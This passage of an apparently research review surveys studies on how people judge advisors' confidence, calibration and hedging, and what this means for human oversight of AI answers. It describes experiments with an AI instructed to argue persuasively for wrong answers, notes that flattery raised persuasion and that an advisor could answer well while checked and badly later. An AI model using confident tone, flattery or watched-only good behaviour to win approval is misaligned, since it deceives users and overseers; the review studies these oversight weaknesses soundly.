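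People may praise careful advice and then ignore it, so it also matters whether they follow it. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 further studies with 17,615 participants, who could earn money for accurate predictions. In one study, participants predicted the total points in American football games and then saw a statistical model's forecast. Some saw only its best guess, such as 45 points. Others also read that there was a 75 percent chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the advisor's.

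Adding such a range, or confidence interval, made people slightly more likely to follow the advice. In the ten studies on sport, they chose the advisor's forecast about 3 percentage points more often. The difference was in this direction in nine of the ten studies but statistically significant in only five. This contradicts the idea that admitting uncertainty makes advice less persuasive. One possible reason, Gaertig and Simmons suggest, is that people whose own guess falls outside the interval take this as a sign that they are wrong.

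In some conditions, Gaertig and Simmons used advice that had a large random element and was worse than the participants' own predictions. Adding an interval seems to have helped this advice as much as it helped good advice. People can therefore take the interval itself as a sign of good advice. It suggests that the advisor understands the problem, and most people cannot check whether the range reflects the real uncertainty.

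These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Price and Stone. Their two advisors both gave probabilities and differed only in how extreme these were. That seems to be a difference in what they predicted rather than in their manner, yet people preferred the more extreme advisor. This may be partly because the students compared two advisors on the same stocks. Someone who knows nothing about a stock should say 50 percent, and an advisor needs some knowledge to justify moving away from that. An advisor who says 65 percent may therefore look less informed than a colleague who says 90, but may seem sensible when judged alone. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly.

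People also differ in how they interpret confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. People with low scores took high confidence as a sign of expertise, but those with high scores tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident advisors were more expert. Palmeira and Heath also found that an advisor who makes several predictions can seem more expert by varying their confidence, even if their average confidence falls. This makes sense because confidence can help distinguish right answers from wrong ones only if it varies.

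The reversal among reflective people disappeared when the situation suggested that certainty was possible. This limits the objection, because most of Gaertig and Simmons's evidence comes from forecasts, where people know that even the best expert can be wrong. The year a treaty was signed, however, is already fixed, so "there's a 70 percent chance it was 1648" can only mean that the speaker doesn't know. It is much harder to admit uncertainty about such facts without seeming less knowledgeable, so the confidence heuristic should be stronger for them than for predictions of sports results.

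### How to sound sure

People often convey certainty better by simply stating a claim than by saying they are certain of it. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, compared plain statements with the same statements described as certain, in nine studies with 2,784 participants. In the first study, one man in a pub says that the distance to a town is 50 miles, and another says he is certain that a different town is 50 miles away. When asked which man seemed more confident, 58 percent of participants chose the one who just stated the distance. Across the studies, people often found the plain version more trustworthy, and they found "it is certain" more credible than "I am certain".

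Teigen and Juanchich suggest that people don't usually vouch for things that nobody doubts. Saying "I am certain" hints that someone might disagree, and that the claim rests on the speaker's judgment rather than on a fact. The word "certain" in the Bayesian example therefore stands for whatever makes an advisor sound sure, and an unqualified statement may do this better than the word itself. An unqualified statement is also harder to hold against the advisor afterwards, because an advisor who never mentioned confidence has made no claim about it that anyone can test.

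Sounding certain seems to give advisors a fairly small advantage in persuading people, even when they are experts. Karmarkar and Tormala reported in 2010 that experts persuaded people more by expressing uncertainty, while non-experts did better by expressing certainty, but a replication by Løhre and others (2024) with 1,018 participants did not support this. According to FORRT, which keeps a record of replications in psychology, expressing certainty in the replication made experts more persuasive by 0.28 standard deviations. The effect for non-experts was 0.10 and not statistically significant.

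Given these objections, the heuristic mainly concerns an advisor's manner. People accept that an outcome is uncertain, and sometimes reward an advisor for saying so, but they give less credit to an advisor who seems to lack confidence. They may revise their opinion when they learn of the advisor's mistakes, but a judge who cannot check the answer may never learn of them.

These experiments suggest that when human judges cannot check two equally accurate AI answers, they should approve the one that sounds more confident more often. This is an inference, because none of the experiments asked people to rate AI answers for training. The difference should be largest on questions that seem to have a settled answer, and small or absent where the less confident answer states a probability firmly instead of apologising for not knowing.

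## When overconfidence costs an advisor its credibility

People who rely on the confidence heuristic trust an advisor who always sounds sure, but only until they learn the advisor was wrong. According to the calibration hypothesis, people judge advisors by whether their confidence matches their accuracy, so they punish confident mistakes more heavily. A modest advisor may then seem more credible than a bold one who made the same mistake.

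### Witnesses who make mistakes

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues tested this idea on courtroom testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Jarrett describes the first of their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). In it, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admittedly unsure. In half of the versions, the witness also made a mistake, saying that a campus thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

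Students believed the confident witness more than the unsure one, unless they read that the witness had made a mistake, in which case they believed the unsure one more. A guilty verdict was as likely when the prosecution witness was unsure and had made the mistake as when the witness was confident and had made none.

The second experiment had 103 participants and two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. Participants believed the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. After that, they found the unsure witness more credible. Neither mistake concerned the accident, so the mistakes presumably mattered because of what they suggested about each witness's confidence in general.

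A juror has good reason to treat the two mistakes differently. Suppose half of the witnesses who say "certain" use the word carefully, and are wrong 5 percent of the time when they say it. The other half use it carelessly and are wrong 40 percent of the time. A juror who can't tell them apart should expect a "certain" claim to be right 77.5 percent of the time. If one of these claims then proves false, Bayes' rule gives

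chance that the witness is careless = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.89

After the mistake, the witness's next "certain" claim has only a 64 percent chance of being right. A witness who said "I think" before making the same mistake should lose much less credibility, because careful witnesses are often wrong when they say only "I think."

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argued in 2008 that people assume confidence is a valid sign of being right until they learn how well someone's confidence has matched their accuracy, which is called calibration. In their two experiments, again with opposing witnesses to a car accident, neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. The use of calibration seems to develop with age. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children of five and six used both confidence and accuracy to judge whom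 to believe, but only adults took calibration into account. Calibration is harder to judge because it requires remembering how sure somebody was as well as whether they were right.

### Confidence in words and in manner

In group experiments from 2013, people with a confident voice and posture kept their status even after the others saw how badly they had done. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) suggests that overconfidence expressed in words has different consequences from overconfidence expressed through manner, because words are easier to prove false.

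In one study, researchers asked 444 people online to choose a partner for a task with a cash prize: naming the emotions on photographed faces. Some participants read what two candidates had said about a practice round. One claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people, and the other expected to have scored below average. Other participants watched half-minute videos in which the candidates gave only background information, such as where they were from. One candidate spread his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the other looked down and spoke softly. Everyone then learned that both candidates had scored below average.

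| How candidates showed confidence | Chose the confident one before seeing scores | Chose the confident one after |
|---|---|---|
| In words | 68% | 40% |
| In manner | 69% | 67% |

A repeat with 201 people and a different task gave nearly the same result.

The confident candidate's ratings fell in both conditions, by 1.6 points on a six-point scale when he had boasted and by 1.3 when he had only looked confident. Most of the difference between the conditions came from the cautious candidates. Ratings of the one who had predicted a poor score did not fall when that score came in, while ratings of the one who had only looked timid fell by 0.6 points. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of admitting a weakness at least as much as the penalty for hiding one.

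Tenney and colleagues attribute the result to plausible deniability. The man in the video never said he had done well, so his score did not contradict him. In a later experiment, a confident manner became a disadvantage when it was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. Plausible deniability may also protect an advisor who states an answer plainly, without claiming to be certain. Teigen and Juanchich found that a plain statement can sound surer than a claim of certainty.

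### When feedback is free, costly or missing

The witness experiments also made the mistake obvious. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) examines what happens when mistakes are harder to see, and its results reconcile the calibration hypothesis with the confidence heuristic.

Their 184 participants estimated people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. An advisor then named a ten-pound range and stated a confidence level, which averaged 95 percent for confident advisors and 30 percent for unsure ones. Participants knew the advisor had seen a full-body picture. For the first five photographs, the advisor was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants learned the true weight after each one. For the next five, the advisor gave no confidence level and participants got no feedback, which let the researchers measure how much influence the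 advisor had kept.

With free feedback, the credibility ratings supported the calibration hypothesis. Confident advisors were rated more credible than unsure ones if they had been right (4.00 against 3.67 out of 5) and less credible if they had been wrong (2.23 against 2.84). Influence depended on the advisor's accuracy, with no significant effect of earlier confidence. Participants gave advice a mean weight of 0.84 if the advisor had been right and 0.54 if the advisor had been wrong. Even after five straight errors, then, an advisor kept considerable influence, perhaps because participants still believed that the advisor had a better picture.

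In a second study, 377 people did a shorter version of the task. One group got free feedback on the advisor's accuracy and another got none. A third could buy it before each photograph for one lottery ticket, which was half of the most they could earn on that photograph. These are the mean weights they gave the advice:

| Feedback | Confident advisor | Unsure advisor | Effect of the advisor's accuracy |
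|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | Large (0.82 if right, 0.53 if wrong) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | None (0.77 if right, 0.79 if wrong) |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | Not significant |

The difference between confident and unsure advisors was statistically significant only when feedback was missing or cost something. People without feedback rated the confident, accurate advisor less credible than people who had seen that the advisor was right (3.54 compared with 4.41), but they followed the advice just as closely (a weight of 0.89 compared with 0.84). Judges' stated doubts may therefore be a poor guide to how closely they will follow advice.

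Fewer than half of the people who could buy feedback ever did. They bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five when the advisor was unsure, but only 0.63 times when the advisor was confident. Confidence thus made people less likely to buy the feedback that would have exposed the advisor. People who never bought feedback gave confident advisors about twice the weight they gave unsure ones (0.83 against 0.42), while buyers treated the two alike. Participants chose whether to buy, so the buyers may have been more careful to begin with.

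Feedback also has to be easy to interpret. Price and Stone's students saw how the stocks had performed and still preferred the overconfident financial advisor. Sah and colleagues point out that both advisors predicted the same direction for every stock, and that the overconfident one was about 15 percentage points surer. Such overconfidence is visible only when the results are tallied. An advisor who is 90 percent sure of 24 predictions should get about 22 right, and a student who looks at one result at a time could easily miss that the advisor got only 18.

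### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People without feedback may still have their own opinions to compare with the advice. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) proposes that such people trust advisors who agree with them, and that agreement increases trust more when they are confident in their own answer.

This can work surprisingly well. If there are two possible answers, and judge and advisor make independent errors, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

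chance of agreement = judge's accuracy × advisor's accuracy + (1 − judge's accuracy) × (1 − advisor's accuracy)

A judge who is right 70 percent of the time will agree with an 80 percent accurate advisor on 62 percent of questions, and with a 60 percent accurate advisor on 54 percent. The better advisor agrees more often, so the judge can rank the two correctly without learning any of the answers. But this method helps least the judges who most need advice, because the difference in agreement shrinks as the judge's own accuracy falls. The 20-point difference in accuracy between the advisors becomes a 16-point difference in agreement for a judge who is right 90 percent of the time, 8 points for one who is right 70 percent of the time, and zero for one who is guessing, since a guesser agrees with every advisor half the time.

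Judges can better estimate an advisor's accuracy by giving more weight to agreement when they are confident in their own answers, provided that they tend to be surer when they are right. Pescetelli and Yeung tested this by asking people which box held more dots. In the first experiment, 46 people received advice from four computer-generated advisors whose errors were independent of theirs. Accurate and well-calibrated advisors had more influence than the others, whether or not participants got feedback after each trial.

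The second experiment broke the link between agreement and accuracy. All the participants were right about seven times in ten. Two of the four advisors are especially informative, and they differed only in what they did when the participant was wrong:

| Out of ten questions | Accurate advisor who often disagrees | Inaccurate advisor who often agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the participant is right (7 questions) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
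| Agrees when the participant is wrong (3 questions) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Total agreement | 6 | 8 |
| Total correct | 8 | 6 |

The inaccurate advisor makes the same mistakes as the participant, as might someone who reads the same news or falls for the same illusion. Without feedback, participants rated advisors as more competent when they agreed with them more often, and the advisors' accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings. Accuracy had a small effect on whose advice participants followed, but agreement had a larger one. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings most, though participants still somewhat favoured advisors who agreed with them.

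A third experiment compared three advisors who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but differed in when they agreed. Without feedback, participants were more influenced by an advisor who tended to agree when they were confident than by one who agreed regardless of their confidence. With feedback, participants rated an advisor who agreed more when they were unsure as more competent than one who agreed more when they were confident. This preference is sensible because support is more useful to someone in doubt. Some of these differences were small, and each group had only about 24 people, but the reversal between groups is what we would expect if people use their own confidence in place of missing feedback.

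### AI advisors with a record of right or wrong answers

Advisors in these experiments said almost nothing beyond their answers. A chatbot can also argue for its answers, which might expose its ignorance or help to hide it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability, facts and logic. They then discussed five of them with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. They were warned that the advisor might not always be correct.

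In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could. To give the model a track record, they had it argue for the right answer in all of the first four conversations ("helpful"), half of them ("mixed") or none of them ("unhelpful"). On the fifth question, the model always argued against the participant's first answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

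Participants in the first experiment learned the right answer after every conversation. On the last question, 95 percent switched to the helpful model's answer, 80 percent to the mixed model's and 61 percent to the unhelpful model's. Participants in the second experiment got no feedback, and they switched at about the same rate for all three models (90, 88 and 89 percent), even though the unhelpful model had already given four wrong answers.

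These figures are high partly because the last question was one that the participant had been very unsure about. By the researchers' estimate, 40 percent of people in the first experiment would have switched by chance. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test. The last question was now the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants had no conversation and saw only a hint, a single line stating which answer was correct. The table gives the share who abandoned their right answer:

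| Feedback and the model's record | After a conversation | After a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, always right before | 67% | 25% |
| Feedback, always wrong before | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, always right before | 38% | 19% |
| No feedback, always wrong before | 48% | 16% |

Without feedback, the record had no detectable effect in conversation. The unhelpful model did better than the helpful one, 48 percent to 38 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

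Feedback made people less likely to be misled by the model with a bad record, but more likely to be misled by the one with a good record. The model with the good record persuaded two thirds of those who had seen it proved right four times to abandon a correct answer, compared with 38 percent of those who had used it without seeing results. Trusting a good record is reasonable, but a judge who does so can be misled if the advisor gives good answers while someone is checking and bad ones later.

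Conversation persuaded 42 percent of people overall, while hints persuaded 17 percent. The benefit of a good record did not differ significantly between conversation and hints on the main measure, so people may have been learning how reliable a signal was rather than building a relationship with the model. Across the experiments, models that flattered participants were more likely to persuade them, even when the flattery came in the opening message. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign flattery at random.

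### Why four wrong answers went unnoticed

Pescetelli and Yeung's participants could judge advisors without feedback, at least when errors were independent, but Jones and colleagues' participants mostly could not. The formula for agreement suggests why. For each participant, Jones and colleagues picked four early questions, two that the participant had answered correctly and two incorrectly. A model that was always right would therefore agree with the participant twice, as would a model that was always wrong. Participants' confidence didn't help them tell the models apart either, because they had been very sure of all four answers.

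In everyday life, people who feel that sure are usually right, so they may detect a bad advisor more easily than these students did. The experiment better represents questions where a judge's firm intuitions are unreliable, such as probability puzzles.

In the second experiment, participants without feedback estimated that the unhelpful model had made false statements more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they switched to its answer just as often. As in Sah and colleagues' study, people expressed doubts that did not affect their decisions. Even with feedback, participants could not tell whether an unhelpful model was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

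Participants also began with high trust in the model, before it had proved itself, and those who received feedback mainly learned to trust it less when it failed. This resembles the presumption that MacCoun and his co-authors described for witnesses, except that Jones and colleagues varied the model's record rather than how sure it sounded. Their results therefore concern finding out that the advisor was wrong, which has to happen before anyone can penalize it for overconfidence.

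### Human advisors and the advantage of truth

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, with human participants as advisors. All the judges got feedback. Over all five conversations, they ended up agreeing with the AI 83 percent of the time and with the human advisors 65 percent. The AI also gained more from a good record. On the last question, judges accepted its answer 90 percent of the time if it had always been right and 55 percent if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51 and 45 percent.

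The human advisors were not experts, and about half the time they had to argue against their own initial answer. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the AI. They may have gained little from being right because they explained their answers badly. The comparison offers little evidence about how judges would treat a doctor or a lawyer.

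If true answers are easier to defend, judges have some protection even without feedback. On the last question of this experiment, human advisors won 65 percent of the time with a true answer and 33 percent with a false one. The AI's gap was smaller, at 78 percent to 63, and not quite statistically significant. Jones and colleagues then combined the conversations from all four experiments in which the truth of the answer was independent of the AI's record. In these, the AI persuaded people of true answers 81 percent of the time and of false ones 71 percent.

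The advantage of arguing for a true answer depended on how sure the judge had been. The estimated advantage was about one percentage point among people who were 50 percent confident in their first answer and about 17 points among those who were 90 percent confident, mainly because people who were confident and right were harder to mislead. Some of the advantage may also have come from the AI giving up, which it did in 8 percent of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer and in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended a true one. Without those conversations, the overall advantage was no longer quite statistically significant.

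A judge who knows little therefore gets almost no help from the truth of an argument, cannot learn much from agreement, and may follow a confident advisor despite having doubts. Feedback can make up for this, but developers need human oversight most on questions where nobody can quickly establish the right answer, because otherwise they could check the AI against that answer directly. Based on these experiments, we predict that human judges overseeing AI on such questions will keep approving confidently wrong systems about as readily as confidently right ones. We expect judges to penalize overconfidence only where they regularly and promptly learn which answers were wrong.

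## How people read certainty and hedging in AI answers

Without feedback, people judging an AI answer have to go by the answer itself, including how sure it sounds. For a language model, though, "confidence" can mean several things, and they often disagree:

| Kind of confidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Internal probability | The model gives option C a probability of 0.46 |
| Stated percentage | "I'm 80 percent sure it's C." |
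| Strengthening or weakening words | "It's definitely C." or "It might be C." |
| Plain statement | "It's C." |

Readers don't normally see the model's internal probability. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues measured it by recording how likely the model was to write A, B, C or D next and rescaling the four probabilities to add up to one. The trivia questions had no lettered options, so the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability that it would answer "true".

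A stated percentage is text the model generates, so it need not match the model's internal probability. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, counted percentages in text collections like those used to train models. They found that 100 is especially common in newspaper articles, which often quote people who are certain, while 50 is more common in books and Reddit comments. They argue that models pick up such habits, so "100 percent" may partly reflect how people write.

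Words are vaguer still. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people took or used "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42. Small changes of wording can also matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on trivia answers that began with different phrases:

| Opening words | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
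| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Few people could explain why "pretty certain" should influence readers so much more than "pretty sure". A model that picks between them by habit will sway its readers even though the choice doesn't reflect a difference in confidence.

Most AI answers contain no words expressing certainty or doubt unless someone asks for them. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) report in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on those strengthened with words of certainty. This fits Teigen and Juanchich's finding that saying "I am certain" can weaken a claim.

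### What readers miss

Steyvers and colleagues measured how closely readers' confidence in a model's answers matches the model's internal confidence. They recruited 301 people in the United States and used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-4o for trivia. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers picked questions on which the model's internal confidence ranged from low to high, so the models made more mistakes than usual. GPT-4o got 63 percent of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85 percent of a larger sample.

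In the first experiment, participants read whatever explanation the model wrote by default. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with discrimination scores of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Readers scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On the exam questions they were badly calibrated, mostly because they overestimated how often the models were right. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly did no better than the rest. On the trivia questions, readers' calibration error was 0.17, close to GPT-4o's own 0.14, yet they were no better at picking out its mistakes.

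### Longer explanations

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Answers without reasons were about nine words long.

Readers' confidence followed the wording, as it should, but it also rose with length. People trusted an answer more with a short explanation than with none, and trusted it most with a long one. But their discrimination score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons, so the extra hundred words made them surer and, if anything, slightly worse at spotting errors. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe this kind of mistake as confusing "stylistic polish" with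 reliability.

### Matching the words to the model

Each question in the second experiment appeared in every style, whatever the model's internal confidence, so the words "not sure" carried no information about accuracy. To see what would have happened if the wording had been informative, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the estimates people made when the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, the fitting wording was "not sure" when the internal probability was 0.65 or less, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "sure" above that.

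| Model | Measure | Model's internal confidence | Readers, default wording | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| PaLM 2 | Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | Calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | Discrimination | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

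Matched wording recovered more than half of the lost discrimination for GPT-3.5 and about a third for PaLM 2. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, discrimination averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried, which is still higher than 0.59.

The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave, not just their tone. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together (the answer is their velocity). When told to explain why it was unsure of this answer, GPT-3.5 suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Readers may therefore have reacted to bad reasons as well as to doubtful words. In a follow-up with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and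 the results followed the same pattern, so the content of the reasons probably doesn't fully explain the effect.

Matched wording did not help people answer the exam questions correctly themselves. This makes sense for people who don't know the subject. If a model's answer has a 40 percent chance of being right, the three other options average 20 percent each, so copying the model is still the best choice. Knowing that an answer is doubtful only helps someone who can act on the doubt, for example by looking up the answer.

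### Use the answer or look it up

Rathi and colleagues asked people to choose between using an AI's response and looking up the answer later. They took 60 very hard geography questions from a trivia site and showed participants each question, such as the capital of Malawi, with only the opening words of the AI's reply, such as "It is most likely". Participants never saw the AI's actual answer, so only the wording could influence them. The study had 45 bilingual participants for each of French, German and Japanese, and each participant answered half of the questions in English.

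On average, people chose to use 65 percent of strongly worded answers. That alone does not show that they trusted the AI too much, since strongly worded answers may usually be right. The researchers therefore had three models answer thousands of exam questions and counted how often strong wording came with a wrong answer. They multiplied the two rates:

overreliance risk = share of strongly worded answers that people use × share of strongly worded answers that are wrong

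For GPT-4o in English, this gives 66 percent × 11 percent, or about 7.5 percent. The average over the four languages was nearly 10 percent for GPT-4o and about 40 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Both figures are based on the same human behaviour. Using two thirds of GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers looks cautious, if anything, when 89 percent of them are right, but it is much riskier with the Llama model, which got 38 percent of its own such answers wrong.

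The calculation combines people's reliance on answers to geography questions with AI errors on exam questions. It assumes that people would use right and wrong answers equally often, though someone who saw the whole answer might recognise a few mistakes. The calculation also leaves out answers with no expression of confidence, which people mostly get. Even with ten examples to imitate, GPT-4o added an expression of confidence to only 29 percent of its English answers.

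GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and Llama 3.1 from July 2024, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are older. These models' error rates are a poor guide to current systems, though people's reactions to words like "definitely" have probably changed less.

The Japanese results are the most relevant to whether hedging protects people, and readers seem to discount hedging where it is a matter of manners. When GPT-4o expressed a level of confidence in Japanese, it used weak wording 59 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent in English. But the bilingual participants were more willing to use hedged answers in Japanese than in English, and the overreliance risk for GPT-4o was higher in Japanese (11.7 percent) than in any of the other three languages.

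### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied how people respond to hedged AI answers when they can check them. Its 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional "AI System A". These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot search assistant and were right on four of the eight questions. One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

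People who saw AI answers without hedges got 63.9 percent of the questions right. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8 percent. With impersonal hedges it was 67.9 percent, which was not a statistically significant increase. People with no AI did best, at 74.2 percent, which may be partly because the AI was no more accurate than chance.

Hedges also made people reject some correct answers. The next table shows how often participants were right, depending on whether the AI was right and whether it hedged:

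| Type of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. An impersonal hedge had larger effects, lowering accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raising it by 15.2 points when it was wrong. Even with a hedge, about half of the wrong answers misled people.

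First-person hedges improved overall accuracy more than impersonal ones even though each one had a smaller effect, possibly because of how people treated the answers without hedges. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group still answered correctly 43.6 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent in the group that never saw a hedge. They also did slightly better when an answer without a hedge was right, so they may have checked more. Readers may apply "I'm not sure" to the AI's other answers because it describes the AI, whereas "it's not clear" describes the question. Participants' comments are consistent with this, as 21 percent of the first-person group attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7 percent of the impersonal group. However, this breakdown was exploratory, and Kim and colleagues did not design the experiment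 to test it.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, but impersonal hedges did not. Gaertig and Simmons found much the same with human advisors. People rated advisors lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for saying the outcome was uncertain. A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has a reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though they helped people most.

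### What current models do

A model that does not know an answer can decline or guess, and how often it guesses is separate from how sure it sounds when it does. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of hard factual questions. Even the best models of November 2025 gave only marginally more right answers than wrong ones on it, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The firm reports how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly.

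By late 2026, this rate varied widely between leading models. It was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92 percent, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the improvement did not make the newer model less accurate.

The more often a model guesses, the less a reader should trust its answers. Suppose three models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first guesses on 92 percent of the rest, which adds about 37 wrong answers, so only 62 percent of its answers are right. The second guesses on 51 percent of the rest, and 75 percent of its answers are right. The third guesses on 4 percent, and 97 percent are right. The three may still sound exactly alike, because the guessing rate does not measure tone: a model that guesses often may admit it, and one that rarely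 guesses may state its few errors flatly.

In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues studied the tone of AI answers. In May 2026 they put 142 factual questions to five models that anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question once in full and once with a key detail missing, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Of the models' wrong answers, 75 percent contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". That total includes 2 percent that used words like "definitely" and 73 percent that were plain statements or had mild qualifiers such as "likely".

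The hedges that did appear were only weakly related to whether an answer was wrong. The models hedged 25 percent of their wrong answers and 11 percent of their right ones, which gives a discrimination score of 0.56. If a reader rejected every hedged answer, 40 percent of the remaining answers would still be wrong, compared with 44 percent of all answers. These models used little or no step-by-step reasoning, and larger commercial ones may do better.

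A model's hedging can also depend on its supposed audience. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. In strict hierarchies the models almost always expressed some uncertainty, while in a neutral setting most of them did so far less often. How well their words and percentages matched their accuracy also varied drastically across roles. A reader who has learned what "probably" means from a model in one setting may have to relearn it in another. Training could make such expressions more consistent, but Ulmer and colleagues report that reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores.

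### Whether more hedging is better

Since most errors come without a hedge, and hedges reduce overreliance, it is tempting to conclude that models should hedge more. Kim and colleagues' figures show when this would backfire. Their AI was wrong half the time, which gave even random hedges plenty of errors to catch. Suppose that people react to each hedge in the same way, but the AI is wrong only 10 percent of the time. The average effect of adding a first-person hedge to a random answer is then

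0.1 × 8.4 − 0.9 × 3.0 = −1.9 percentage points

The figure for an impersonal hedge is −9.0 points. By the same calculation, random first-person hedges improve accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 26 percent of the time, and random impersonal hedges only if it is wrong more than about 43 percent of the time. Random hedging therefore does more harm when the model is more accurate. If the AI hedged only its wrong answers, every hedge would help.

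These percentages come from one small set of medical questions, and the calculation leaves out any effect of hedges on how people treat other answers, as well as the time people spend checking. In Kim and colleagues' first-person group, people searched the web for 34 percent of the hedged answers and 23 percent of the others. That effort is worthwhile if it goes to the doubtful answers. If the AI hedges everything, people must either check everything, which defeats much of the purpose of asking, or ignore the hedges.

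Steyvers and colleagues' data on readers support the same conclusion. When the wording was unrelated to the model's internal confidence, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They did much better on the answers where the wording happened to match that confidence.

These experiments suggest that human judges can't use an AI's wording to tell its right answers from its wrong ones if it sounds certain of everything or hedges everything. If it always sounds certain, they should approve most of its errors. Constant hedging should make them reject more answers at first, both right and wrong, but have less effect as they get used to it. These predictions are inferences, because none of the experiments compared an AI that always hedged with one that never did, or followed judges long enough to see them adapt.

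## When an explanation helps a judge and when it only persuades

A judge who learns nothing from an AI's tone can still look at its reasons. A justification can serve as evidence if the judge checks it, or as a cue if the judge accepts the recommendation just because there seem to be reasons for it.

Suppose an accountant tells his client that she owes £1,240 in tax. If he shows her the four amounts that make up the total, she can redo the addition. If he instead mentions "the interaction between the two reliefs", she learns only that he has a reason, and the phrase would sound just as convincing if he had misunderstood the reliefs.

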